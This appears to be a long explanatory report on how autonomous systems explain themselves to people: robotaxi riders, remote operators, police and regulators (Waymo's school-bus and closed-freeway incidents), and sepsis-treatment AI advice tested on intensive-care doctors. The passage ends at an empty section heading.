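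Riders liked seeing the route, partly because they could tell the car was not taking a detour to increase the fare. They were less happy with explanations of problems. One rider's car met another robotaxi at a turn, and neither moved for what the rider thought was 10 or 20 minutes. The screen kept showing "there is a car ahead". The message was true but left out how the car would get out of the situation and when anyone would help.

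Another rider saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and had no idea what it meant. The rider needed to know whether the car could still drive safely and whether to do anything. If the car was going to pull over, a message such as "One camera has stopped working; the car will pull over at the next safe place" would have answered both questions.

The most serious gaps concerned emergencies. While one of the researchers was riding in the car, it began moving abnormally slowly. She panicked and wanted to get out, but could see no emergency button. She eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver then stopped the car. Nobody explained what had gone wrong, then or later.

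Deng and He also found problems with the safety information. The cars did not show a safety video on every trip, and the video's text was small and hard to read. One video told riders to press an emergency button to open the door, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. In Pony.ai cars, the SOS button was above the front passenger seat, where it was easy to miss.

All the interviewees were between 19 and 29, and other companies may do better. But the researchers saw the problems with the emergency instructions themselves, so that finding does not depend on how typical the riders were. Older people and people less used to technology might find the instructions even harder to follow.

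### How much to explain, and when

Filling these gaps with constant explanation can distract a driver, annoy a passenger and make important messages harder to notice. In the study of silent failures, drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display gave them too much to take in.

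Passengers rarely need ordinary driving explained. Participants in the first study by Molaei and colleagues asked little about uneventful drives, and Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite another study in which people wanted explanations mainly for emergencies and near-crashes. A robotaxi could therefore stay quiet by default, explain surprising manoeuvres in one sentence and answer questions about anything else.

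Explanations on request also suit some passengers who cannot see the road. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people, participants wanted to request information when they needed it, so it would not overwhelm them. One wanted to ask "what just happened?" after hard braking. Another remembered a companion explaining that someone had pulled out in front of them, which a sighted passenger might have seen.

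Explanations on request do not work as well for a Level 2 driver. During a silent failure, the car does not detect the problem, so it sends no message, and the driver may not know there is anything to ask about. The driver needs a display that is always visible but simple enough to check at a glance. The evidence from Wang and colleagues favours showing only what the car has detected, without its planned path.

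Designers can also use touch to convey less urgent information. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) proposes touch cues that keep drivers aware of road conditions while they do something else. Takeover requests usually combine signals such as sounds and text, so a touch-only cue is less likely to be mistaken for one. Drivers would still have to learn what each cue meant.

The right amount of information also varies between people and journeys. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, argues against giving everyone the same explanations and suggests that a grandmother and her 16-year-old grandson may need different ones, as may someone riding through a blizzard. A simple setting for more or less detail would accommodate some of these differences. As with progress reports from in-car assistants, a new rider might want more detail at first and less once the car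 is familiar. The setting should not affect warnings about danger.

### A briefing before the first ride

Some explanations are easier to give before the car moves. Almost a quarter of the questions that Molaei and colleagues collected were about what the car can do and how it works. An agent summary could answer many of these in a minute or two. The app could show it to first-time riders while they wait for the car. One of Deng and He's interviewees said this wait took around ten minutes.

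The briefing should concentrate on behaviour that is likely to surprise a passenger. Based on the riders' accounts, it might include clips of the car:

- driving through an ordinary junction
- slowing beside a parked van when nobody is visible
- waiting a long time for a gap that a human driver would take
- stopping for a harmless object, such as a bag blown up by the wind
- getting stuck, followed by a rider using the help button and opening the door

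An algorithm that ranks moments by Q-values might leave out the long wait, because the car loses little by waiting. The company could instead look for moments when riders contacted customer service or asked for an explanation. It would then have to check that the clips accurately showed how often such moments happen.

As in the Frogger experiment, showing a mixture of common and rare situations should work better than showing only problems. In their second study, Molaei and colleagues showed people only crashes and near-crashes, then asked whether self-driving cars can recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them. They report that every participant wrongly answered no.

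The driver of a partly automated car needs a longer briefing with practice. It should show failures both with and without a takeover request, so that the driver doesn't assume the car is driving safely just because it gives no warning. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which trained drivers reacted faster in emergencies than untrained drivers, and their trust better matched the car's abilities. Drivers would need a new briefing after an update that changes how the car behaves, because their understanding of it may no longer be correct.

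## Explaining a self-driving car to remote staff, emergency crews and regulators

When a driverless taxi gets stuck, nobody inside can take the wheel, so help has to come from outside, perhaps from an employee in a distant office or a police officer at the scene. Both have only seconds to understand the situation, and the officer may have no way to query the car. A regulator may later have to decide whether the car should be allowed on that kind of road. The regulator has weeks to do this, but needs information about thousands of journeys.

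### How remote assistance works

A typical request for remote assistance has four steps:

1. The car meets something it cannot resolve, such as a blocked lane or a signal it can't read.
2. It sends a question to the remote staff, with views from its cameras.
3. A member of staff studies the views and answers the question, approves a manoeuvre or suggests a path.
4. The car's software decides whether to act on the advice.

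Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, note that Cruise, Motional and Zoox also show their staff a simplified picture of the road and the objects the car has detected. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies operating in the United States.

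Waymo's remote staff do not watch the cars between requests, so they first see the scene when a request arrives. The time they have for each request depends on how often the cars need help. Waymo has about 43 vehicles per staff member, so if every car sent one request an hour, each person would get a new one every 84 seconds. If every car sent one every ten minutes, each person would get one every 14 seconds. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't work out how long an explanation for these staff can be.

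The connection to remote staff adds a delay, which Waymo puts at a median of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American offices and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer spend about 0.3 seconds in transit for the American offices and 0.5 for the others, on top of the time the person takes to think. A car travelling at 35 mph would cover about five metres in 0.3 seconds and eight in 0.5. The delay matters less if the car has stopped, but the scene can still change while someone is looking at it.

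### What seven companies told a US senator

Markey's office questioned Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Apart from their silence about how often staff step in, it reported these findings:

- Only Waymo has remote staff overseas. They make up half of its remote workforce.
- Waymo requires these staff to have a local driving licence, but not an American one. At the other companies, the only staff without an American licence were a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability.
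- Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. In the worst case, May Mobility's delay could reach 500 milliseconds and Zoox's 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.
- Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

The delays are hard to judge. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but remote drivers have to steer continuously, and the office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Several companies said their cars would move to a safe state, typically by pulling over, if staff could not reply in time.

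The claim about dangerous advice matters most because, if it is true, a mistake by a tired or badly trained employee should do little harm. Markey's office doubts the claim because of an incident involving a school bus.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signs, which swing out from the side of the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is still investigating the case but gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

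The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before a staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus with its stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

Markey's office asks whether the person had an American licence and whether a slow connection had given them an outdated view. Neither seems likely to be the main cause. The staff without American licences work overseas, and this person was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the Waymo moved off, so a view half a second old would have shown much the same thing.

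The question may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could refer to either. It also left out what the car would do next. Four cars had already passed the bus, which may have made it seem that traffic was free to move. The NTSB has not yet explained the person's answer, so these are only possibilities.

A clearer request might read: "The car has stopped for a school bus. Are the bus's red lights flashing or its stop arms out? If you answer no, the car will drive past." A replay of the previous ten seconds would help if the current image was taken between flashes.

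Designers also have to decide whether to show the car's own assessment. If the car had detected the stop arms, showing this would have revealed the conflict. But a person with 14 seconds might confirm whatever the screen suggested, which is over-reliance. Designers can avoid this by collecting the person's answer first, then comparing it with the car's assessment. If they conflict, the car waits and a second person checks. Waiting takes a few seconds, while a wrong move could kill a child, so the software should need stronger evidence to go than to stay.

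The Austin case shows that a car can follow wrong advice, but not how often it would. The companies could measure this by giving their software wrong answers in simulation and counting how many it rejects. That figure would be more useful to a regulator than an assurance that the software can reject advice.

### Choosing what remote staff see

More context takes longer to read, so the display has to be selective. Wolf and Diermeyer interviewed nine experts with at least a year's experience of operating vehicles remotely, five about remote driving and four about remote assistance. The experts first mapped out what the car and the person do from when the car needs help until it continues by itself. They then rated 57 pieces of information as irrelevant, nice to have or necessary at each stage.

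The researchers used the ratings to design two displays, one that showed the same information throughout and one that showed less while the car drove itself and added the rest when the car needed help. In an online test, 36 people used both displays to guide a car along about 50 metres of an American street by clicking on photographs to show it where to go. They rated how easy each display was to use, said which they preferred and sorted the pieces of information by importance.

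Changing the display to suit the task is sensible, but this test is weak evidence for it. Everyone used the unchanging display first, so practice may have made the second one seem easier. The participants also had to choose a path, so the test could not show whether either display would help someone notice a stop arm. A simpler screen for monitoring would not help Waymo's staff much, because they need a first screen that makes an unfamiliar scene clear.

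### Police officers and emergency crews

A police officer directing traffic has even less information and cannot see what the car has detected. The officer needs to know whether the car has interpreted a hand signal correctly, whether it will stay where it is, and how to get it moved.

Waymo's cars have failed on the second point. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer and there was a collision. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The officer had good reason to think the car had understood, because it followed the directions at first. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

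A message on the outside of the car, such as "Stopped for officer. Will wait for your signal," could help in such cases. It would have to match what the car will do. If the car would move off after losing sight of the officer, the message would make the situation more dangerous.

After a crash, the people who arrive first need to know whether the car might move and whom to call. Waymo certifies an American team to work with emergency services and manage what happens after a collision. In January, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that a remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. This is a useful model because staff contacted the emergency services without waiting for anyone at the scene to work out how to make contact.

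California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that California emergency officials can also send an electronic request for a company's whole fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The state can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule, and the new regulations also set standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News. Such a request suits a large fire, but it is less useful to a firefighter with one car parked across a hose, who needs a phone number on the car and instructions for moving it by hand. Crews should learn these before an emergency, just as passengers should learn how to open the door.

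### What investigators need from the records

The NTSB relies on video for the order of events in its account of the Austin Waymo incident. Video from outside a car can show that it passed a bus, but not why.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, about cars that stopped or slowed for school buses in autumn 2025, then drove on too early. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. An August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so some calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved. Waymo had fixed all the affected cars by 17 November.

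The Austin incident came two months later. On video, it would look much like the earlier ones, since in each a Waymo responds to a bus and then passes it. But in Austin, the car had also received a wrong answer from a person. An investigator needs records from inside the system to tell such cases apart:

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the remote agent see? | The exact images and text on the screen, and how long they were there |
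| Did the delay matter? | The times at which the car sent the question and the agent received and answered it |
| What did the car detect? | Its estimate of the lights and stop arms at each moment |
| Did the answer change its behaviour? | Its planned action before and after the answer |
| Would it happen again? | The software version, and enough sensor data to replay the event |

The last row allows the most informative test, in which an investigator could replay the event with the answer "Yes" and then with no answer. If the car stays put both times, the wrong answer caused it to move. If it moves in either replay, the fault lies at least partly in the driving software, and better training for remote staff would not solve the problem.

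### California's freeway ban

A licensing authority has to judge how the cars will behave in a whole class of situations. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to do this for roadworks. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. By then, Waymo's cars had been driving into closed lanes for seven months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
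|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into roadworks in Phoenix, after cars missed signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Paused freeway rides, then recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software again on 6 November |
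| 9 November | Three cars entered a closure marked with cones | Halted freeway operations across the country after California's ban |

In the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the events of April and May, Waymo wrote that its cars entered the roadworks because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the car detects the roadworks but responds wrongly. In the second, its representation of the road is wrong, so it treats a closed lane as open. To show that it has fixed the first fault, Waymo has to test cars at roadworks with another hazard nearby. For the second, it has to test them with many kinds of cones, signs and lighting.

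The June update addressed both faults and made cars slow down if they detected possible roadworks. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Its form gives 25 June as the start of the return to freeways, but *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that passenger rides came back gradually from late July. The eight incidents in the autumn began about three months after the last car received the update. November's update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but three more cars drove into a closed lane three days later.

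The ban also followed a second kind of incident, on Highway 280, where highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. In a statement to KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

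Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in the conditions they are designed for, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police directing traffic. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo still had no final fix for how its cars handle closed lanes and was keeping its driverless service off freeways. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its taxis still ran on ordinary streets.

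### Crash statistics and accounts of single incidents

Nusca reports Waymo's claim that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. These figures bear on whether robotaxis should be on the road at all. They also give the DMV a reason to keep a restriction narrow, since riders who can't take a Waymo on a freeway may take a human-driven car instead.

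However, an overall reduction in crashes can't show that the cars are safe around roadworks. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have 270 crashes in 270 million miles, and Waymo, with 82% fewer, would have about 49. If 270,000 of those miles were through roadworks, and Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, that would add fewer than three crashes, and the overall reduction would still be 81%.

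Crash statistics leave out near misses. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind its November recall, so those events would not change its figures, even though they could have endangered people working in the lanes.

Human drivers make these mistakes too, and five passed the school bus in Austin. A fair assessment should compare how often people and robotaxis make such mistakes. But thousands of robotaxis share the same software, so one fault can affect many cars at once, as may have happened with the seven in May.

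An account of one incident can explain a failure in detail without showing what other failures remain. Waymo gave a specific, plausible explanation for the early school-bus cases and changed its software to match. Yet Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents now under investigation happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. The regulator is examining whether that fix was adequate. Whatever it finds, the Austin case shows at least one other way a car could end up passing a bus.

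Distance driven is also poor evidence of how a car handles particular situations. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*), but a car could drive that far and encounter hardly any closed freeway lanes.

### What a summary of behaviour at roadworks would contain

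The DMV needs a global explanation limited to one class of situations. An agent summary could provide it, but only with counts as well as clips. It would need these parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Encounters | The number of closures the cars met, split by type: planned or unplanned, ramp or lane, day or night, with or without police |
| Outcomes | How often cars avoided the closure, needed remote help, stopped in a dangerous place or drove in |
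| Clips | Some ordinary successes and every entry, starting early enough to show the first sign or cone |
| Causes | For each entry, whether the car failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway |
| Effect of the update | What the old and new software do in the same recorded situations |
| Gaps | Types of closure that the cars have met too rarely to judge |

The cars' own records can't be the only source of encounters, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will log an ordinary stretch of road, which HIGHLIGHTS may well skip. Waymo could compare its cars' routes with highway authorities' records of closures. For unplanned closures, it could use police reports and have people review a random sample of video.

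The number of encounters determines how much a clean record proves. If cars meet *n* closures and enter none, the true rate of entry could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean encounters, that limit is one in 100, which could mean up to ten entries a day for a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean encounters. These would also have to be reasonably independent, because 50 cars passing the same cones on the same night mostly provide evidence about those cones.

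Simulation can supply more encounters, provided the simulated signs and cones look the same to the car's sensors as real ones. Waymo would have to check this by recreating the known failures, including the three on 9 November. If the old software doesn't drive into the closure in the simulator, the simulator is missing something, and a good result for the new software would prove little.

The summary should also separate what the car does by itself from what it does with help. Since June, Waymo has used information about planned closures to keep its cars away from them. This is a good precaution, but it doesn't show that the cars can recognise cones, which they would need to do at an emergency closure that isn't on any list. The DMV should therefore ask for separate results with that information switched off.

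## Explaining treatment recommendations to clinicians at the bedside

Clinicians have to judge a treatment recommendation without a correct answer to compare it with. Highway records can show whether a lane was closed when a robotaxi drove into it, but no comparable record shows whether a patient with sepsis received the right dose of a drug.

### How the AI Clinician learned to recommend doses

Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs receive too little blood. Habli and colleagues describe the traditional treatment, in which doctors aimed for an average pressure above 65 mmHg, gave intravenous fluid until it brought no further improvement, and then added a vasopressor if the patient was still in shock. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

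Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn a better balance from past records. Their method had five steps:

1. Divide each patient's record into four-hour blocks, with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Sort the blocks into the 750 states, each a group of similar patients.
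3. Combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor to get 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action in each state led to each of the other states, to survival or to death.
5. Reward survival to 90 days, penalise death, and calculate which action has the highest expected reward in each state.

Suppose that for patients in one state, a low dose of vasopressor led to a better state, scored at 60 points, in 70% of past cases and to a worse one, scored at −20, in the other 30%. The low dose has a value of (0.7 × 60) + (0.3 × −20) = 36. If giving no vasopressor led to each of those two states half the time, its value is 20, so the software recommends the low dose. Because the value of each state depends on the treatments that follow, the software repeats the calculation until its recommendations stop changing.

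The resulting policy gives less fluid than doctors do and uses vasopressors more often. In a second set of records, from 128 hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time. Under the AI Clinician's policy, they would have received them 30% of the time.

The developers left out treatments that doctors rarely gave, but some recommendations would still surprise a doctor. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. The reply also stresses that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for use on patients.

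### Judging advice without a right answer

Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician would have recommended. This is encouraging, but the reason may be that doctors' doses match the software's most often for patients who are easier to treat.

The developers also scored the policy with weighted importance sampling, a method that gives more weight to records in which doctors did what the policy would have done. Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving nobody any drugs usually scored higher than the doctors by this measure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that, for such a policy, the method counts only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that this bias cannot explain the AI Clinician's high score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a fair answer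 to that objection, but the example also shows how much a score from past records can depend on which patients the calculation leaves out.

Clinicians can't tell from short-term readings alone whether a recommended treatment will help the patient. Extra fluid may raise blood pressure now but harm the organs later, and trials comparing blood-pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality.

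In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for wrong decisions instead of right ones. They defined four they considered obviously dangerous, then counted how often doctors had made them when the situation arose.

| Dangerous decision | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 53.7% |
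| The maximum dose of vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation | 53.8% |
| The maximum dose of fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made the first, second and fourth decisions less often than doctors, with no clear difference for the third. After the researchers retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, it made 12% fewer of them in total than the doctors did. Doctors made two of these "obviously" dangerous decisions more than half the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Someone who can see the patient is therefore still needed, even if a list of forbidden doses can catch the worst advice.

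### A simple explanation that added nothing

In the 2023 experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, Nagendran and colleagues compared four versions of a prescribing screen, using 24 patients. One version showed only the medical data. The others added the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The table shows how far each addition moved prescriptions, up or down, from those of doctors who saw only the data.

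| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice had a statistically significant effect with or without the explanation. The effect of other doctors' doses was not significant.

The explanation may have failed because doctors could learn from it why the software had put the patient in a particular group, but not why patients in that group should receive the recommended dose. It listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the group's average. Some doctors also commented that these measurements made little physiological sense.

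Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

The advice also changed how much doctors' prescriptions varied. They became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than doctors would otherwise have given, and more varied when it was higher. A hospital hoping for more consistent treatment could therefore end up with less consistent treatment.

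### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The doctors in that experiment worked from data on a computer. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues set up a room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors assessed six patients and prescribed doses for the next hour. They then saw advice on a large screen and could change their doses.

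The researchers had written the advice themselves, and for two of the six patients it was dangerous. One example was a large increase in vasopressor for someone with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. At the end, the doctors said whether they would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

The doctors stopped unsafe advice 83% of the time and safe advice 29% of the time. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. The paper's abstract says 92% "rejected" the advice, which makes the doctors sound more decisive than they were. In about 13 of the 76 encounters with unsafe advice, the doctor did not stop it, and in about six of those did not ask for a senior opinion either.

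Junior doctors (those with less than five years' experience in intensive care) asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). When these requests are counted, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe advice and seniors 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, then accepted the unsafe advice they had earlier stopped.

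Some doctors who would have stopped the machine may still have moved towards its advice. Doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after seeing unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from normal practice, which left more room for doctors to move towards them. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

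### Where the doctors looked

The screen in the simulated ward also showed four explanations at once:

- a description in words of how much higher the Q-value of the recommended dose was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past patients who had most influenced the system's training

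Nineteen of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses that recorded where they looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but with so few doctors this difference could be due to chance.

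None of the four explanations clearly helped. Doctors rated the past-patient explanation least useful, at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at each explanation. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice, perhaps because they had already examined the patient.

This experiment can't show that good explanations are useless. For each patient, the explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or dangerous, so they couldn't reveal which advice was dangerous. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for a doctor to reject on medical knowledge alone. Doctors spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case, with no time pressure. A harder test would give a tired doctor one minute to judge a dose that is only slightly wrong.

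### Weak advice in difficult cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined less obvious errors. Their system finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. When they scored it on the records of 6,928 patients, it did better than doctors overall but lost its advantage when the plausible treatments differed widely or when several organ systems gave abnormal readings. Doctors in earlier research had said they most wanted help with these complex cases.

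The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care doctors between four and six complex cases each. For each case, the doctors chose one of 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours, taking a median of 106 seconds. Five experts had already rated every plan, and a choice counted as optimal if no other plan had a higher rating. Up to four plans tied for the top rating in a case.

Each doctor had one case without advice. For the rest, they saw one of three kinds:

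| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if doctors had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the lists of options to leave doctors more room to think for themselves. None of the three kinds of advice was reliably better or worse than no advice.

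Doctors often improved a weak recommendation by changing part of it. For example, if the system recommended a litre of fluid and a second vasopressor, a doctor might give the fluid but wait before adding the drug. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of choices were one step away from it, compared with 25.5% without advice, and these plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. When the recommendation was good, choices one step away from it fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study using the AI Clinician, found a similar group of clinicians who accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected others.

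Doctors also relied on the advice too much at times. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Adjusting a plan by one step also helps only if a good plan is nearby, and there may not be one near an extreme dose.

Five doctors who saw a single recommendation commented that it made them think harder about the patient. Some who saw several options found it frustrating that the system gave conflicting plans similar support. Twenty-three of those who saw options to avoid would have preferred to know what to do. If a screen has to be brief, these results favour showing one recommendation first and keeping the alternatives for doctors who ask.

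### The information that changed decisions

An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked at how each piece of information on the screen affected doctors' thinking. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, first observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 fellows, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, to think aloud while treating four complex patients. Each fellow had a different AI display for three patients and none for the fourth. Several kinds of information changed what they did:

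| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What colleagues usually do | A doctor planned to stop fluid and give diuretics, which remove fluid. On learning that almost nobody had done this for similar patients, the doctor looked for another way to prevent overload. |
| Unusual features | The display flagged a history of heart-valve disease. Four of five doctors investigated, decided that the problem had resolved and concluded that the patient could take more fluid. |
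| Risk under each plan | A doctor choosing between diuretics and no treatment gave diuretics, because similar patients had done better with them. |
| A plan the doctor had not considered | Twelve of 19 doctors considered diuretics when the display mentioned them, and nine gave them. Only one of six doctors without AI considered them. |

A list of the patient's most typical features had no visible effect. This may help explain the 2023 result, because the AI Clinician's explanation also listed ways the patient was typical. Doctors seem to learn more from what makes a patient different.

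However, the study did not measure whether the decisions were better, and it had only five or six decisions for each combination of patient and display. Information about colleagues can spread a common mistake as easily as good practice. Because simply mentioning diuretics had an effect, designers can also influence treatment by choosing which options to list.

### Why advice on routine decisions causes friction

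Doctors in the same study saw little use for advice on decisions that guidelines already settle, such as starting antibiotics, fluid or vasopressors when they first suspect sepsis. Reading advice that matches the protocol wastes the doctor's time, and if the advice differs, treatment waits while the doctor works out why. For these decisions, doctors wanted the software at most to confirm that they had followed the guideline.

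The clinicians were more interested in help with decisions that depend on judgement, such as how much fluid to give after the first few hours, or which treatment to withdraw first as a patient recovers. One specialist described the unit as "an evidence-free zone" for such decisions.

The software can't easily predict which decisions a doctor will find difficult. The researchers chose all four patients for their complexity, but many participants thought some of the decisions were straightforward. One solution is to offer advice only when similar patients received widely differing treatments. But these were among the cases where the system tested on 228 doctors did worst, so the screen should warn that the advice is less reliable.

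Several fellows wanted to form their own view first and see unusual features afterwards, particularly if the patient was not improving. The software could therefore wait until the doctor has entered a provisional dose, then point out anything that might change it.

### What nurses and doctors want from alerts

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about software that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate. The software only makes forecasts, so it is not an agent, but its users work under the same pressures as clinicians who would use one.

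Six participants said an explanation is needed more when the patient's condition or the decision is more complex. One nurse thought a bed transfer needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be chronic lung disease. Two said junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. This is plausible, but two opinions are weak evidence, and in the 2023 experiment experience made no clear difference to how closely doctors followed the AI's advice. In the simulated ward, juniors' main protection was asking a colleague, and explanations should not discourage this.

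The researchers also showed participants correct alerts with two explanations that disagreed about the causes. The disagreement did not worry the participants much, because they would examine the patient anyway. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But every alert was correct, so the exercise did not test how people react to a false alarm with a convincing explanation.

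Ten participants wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, rather than facts they already knew, such as how long the patient had been in hospital. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. One senior doctor would trust the software to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

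### Time, expertise and liability

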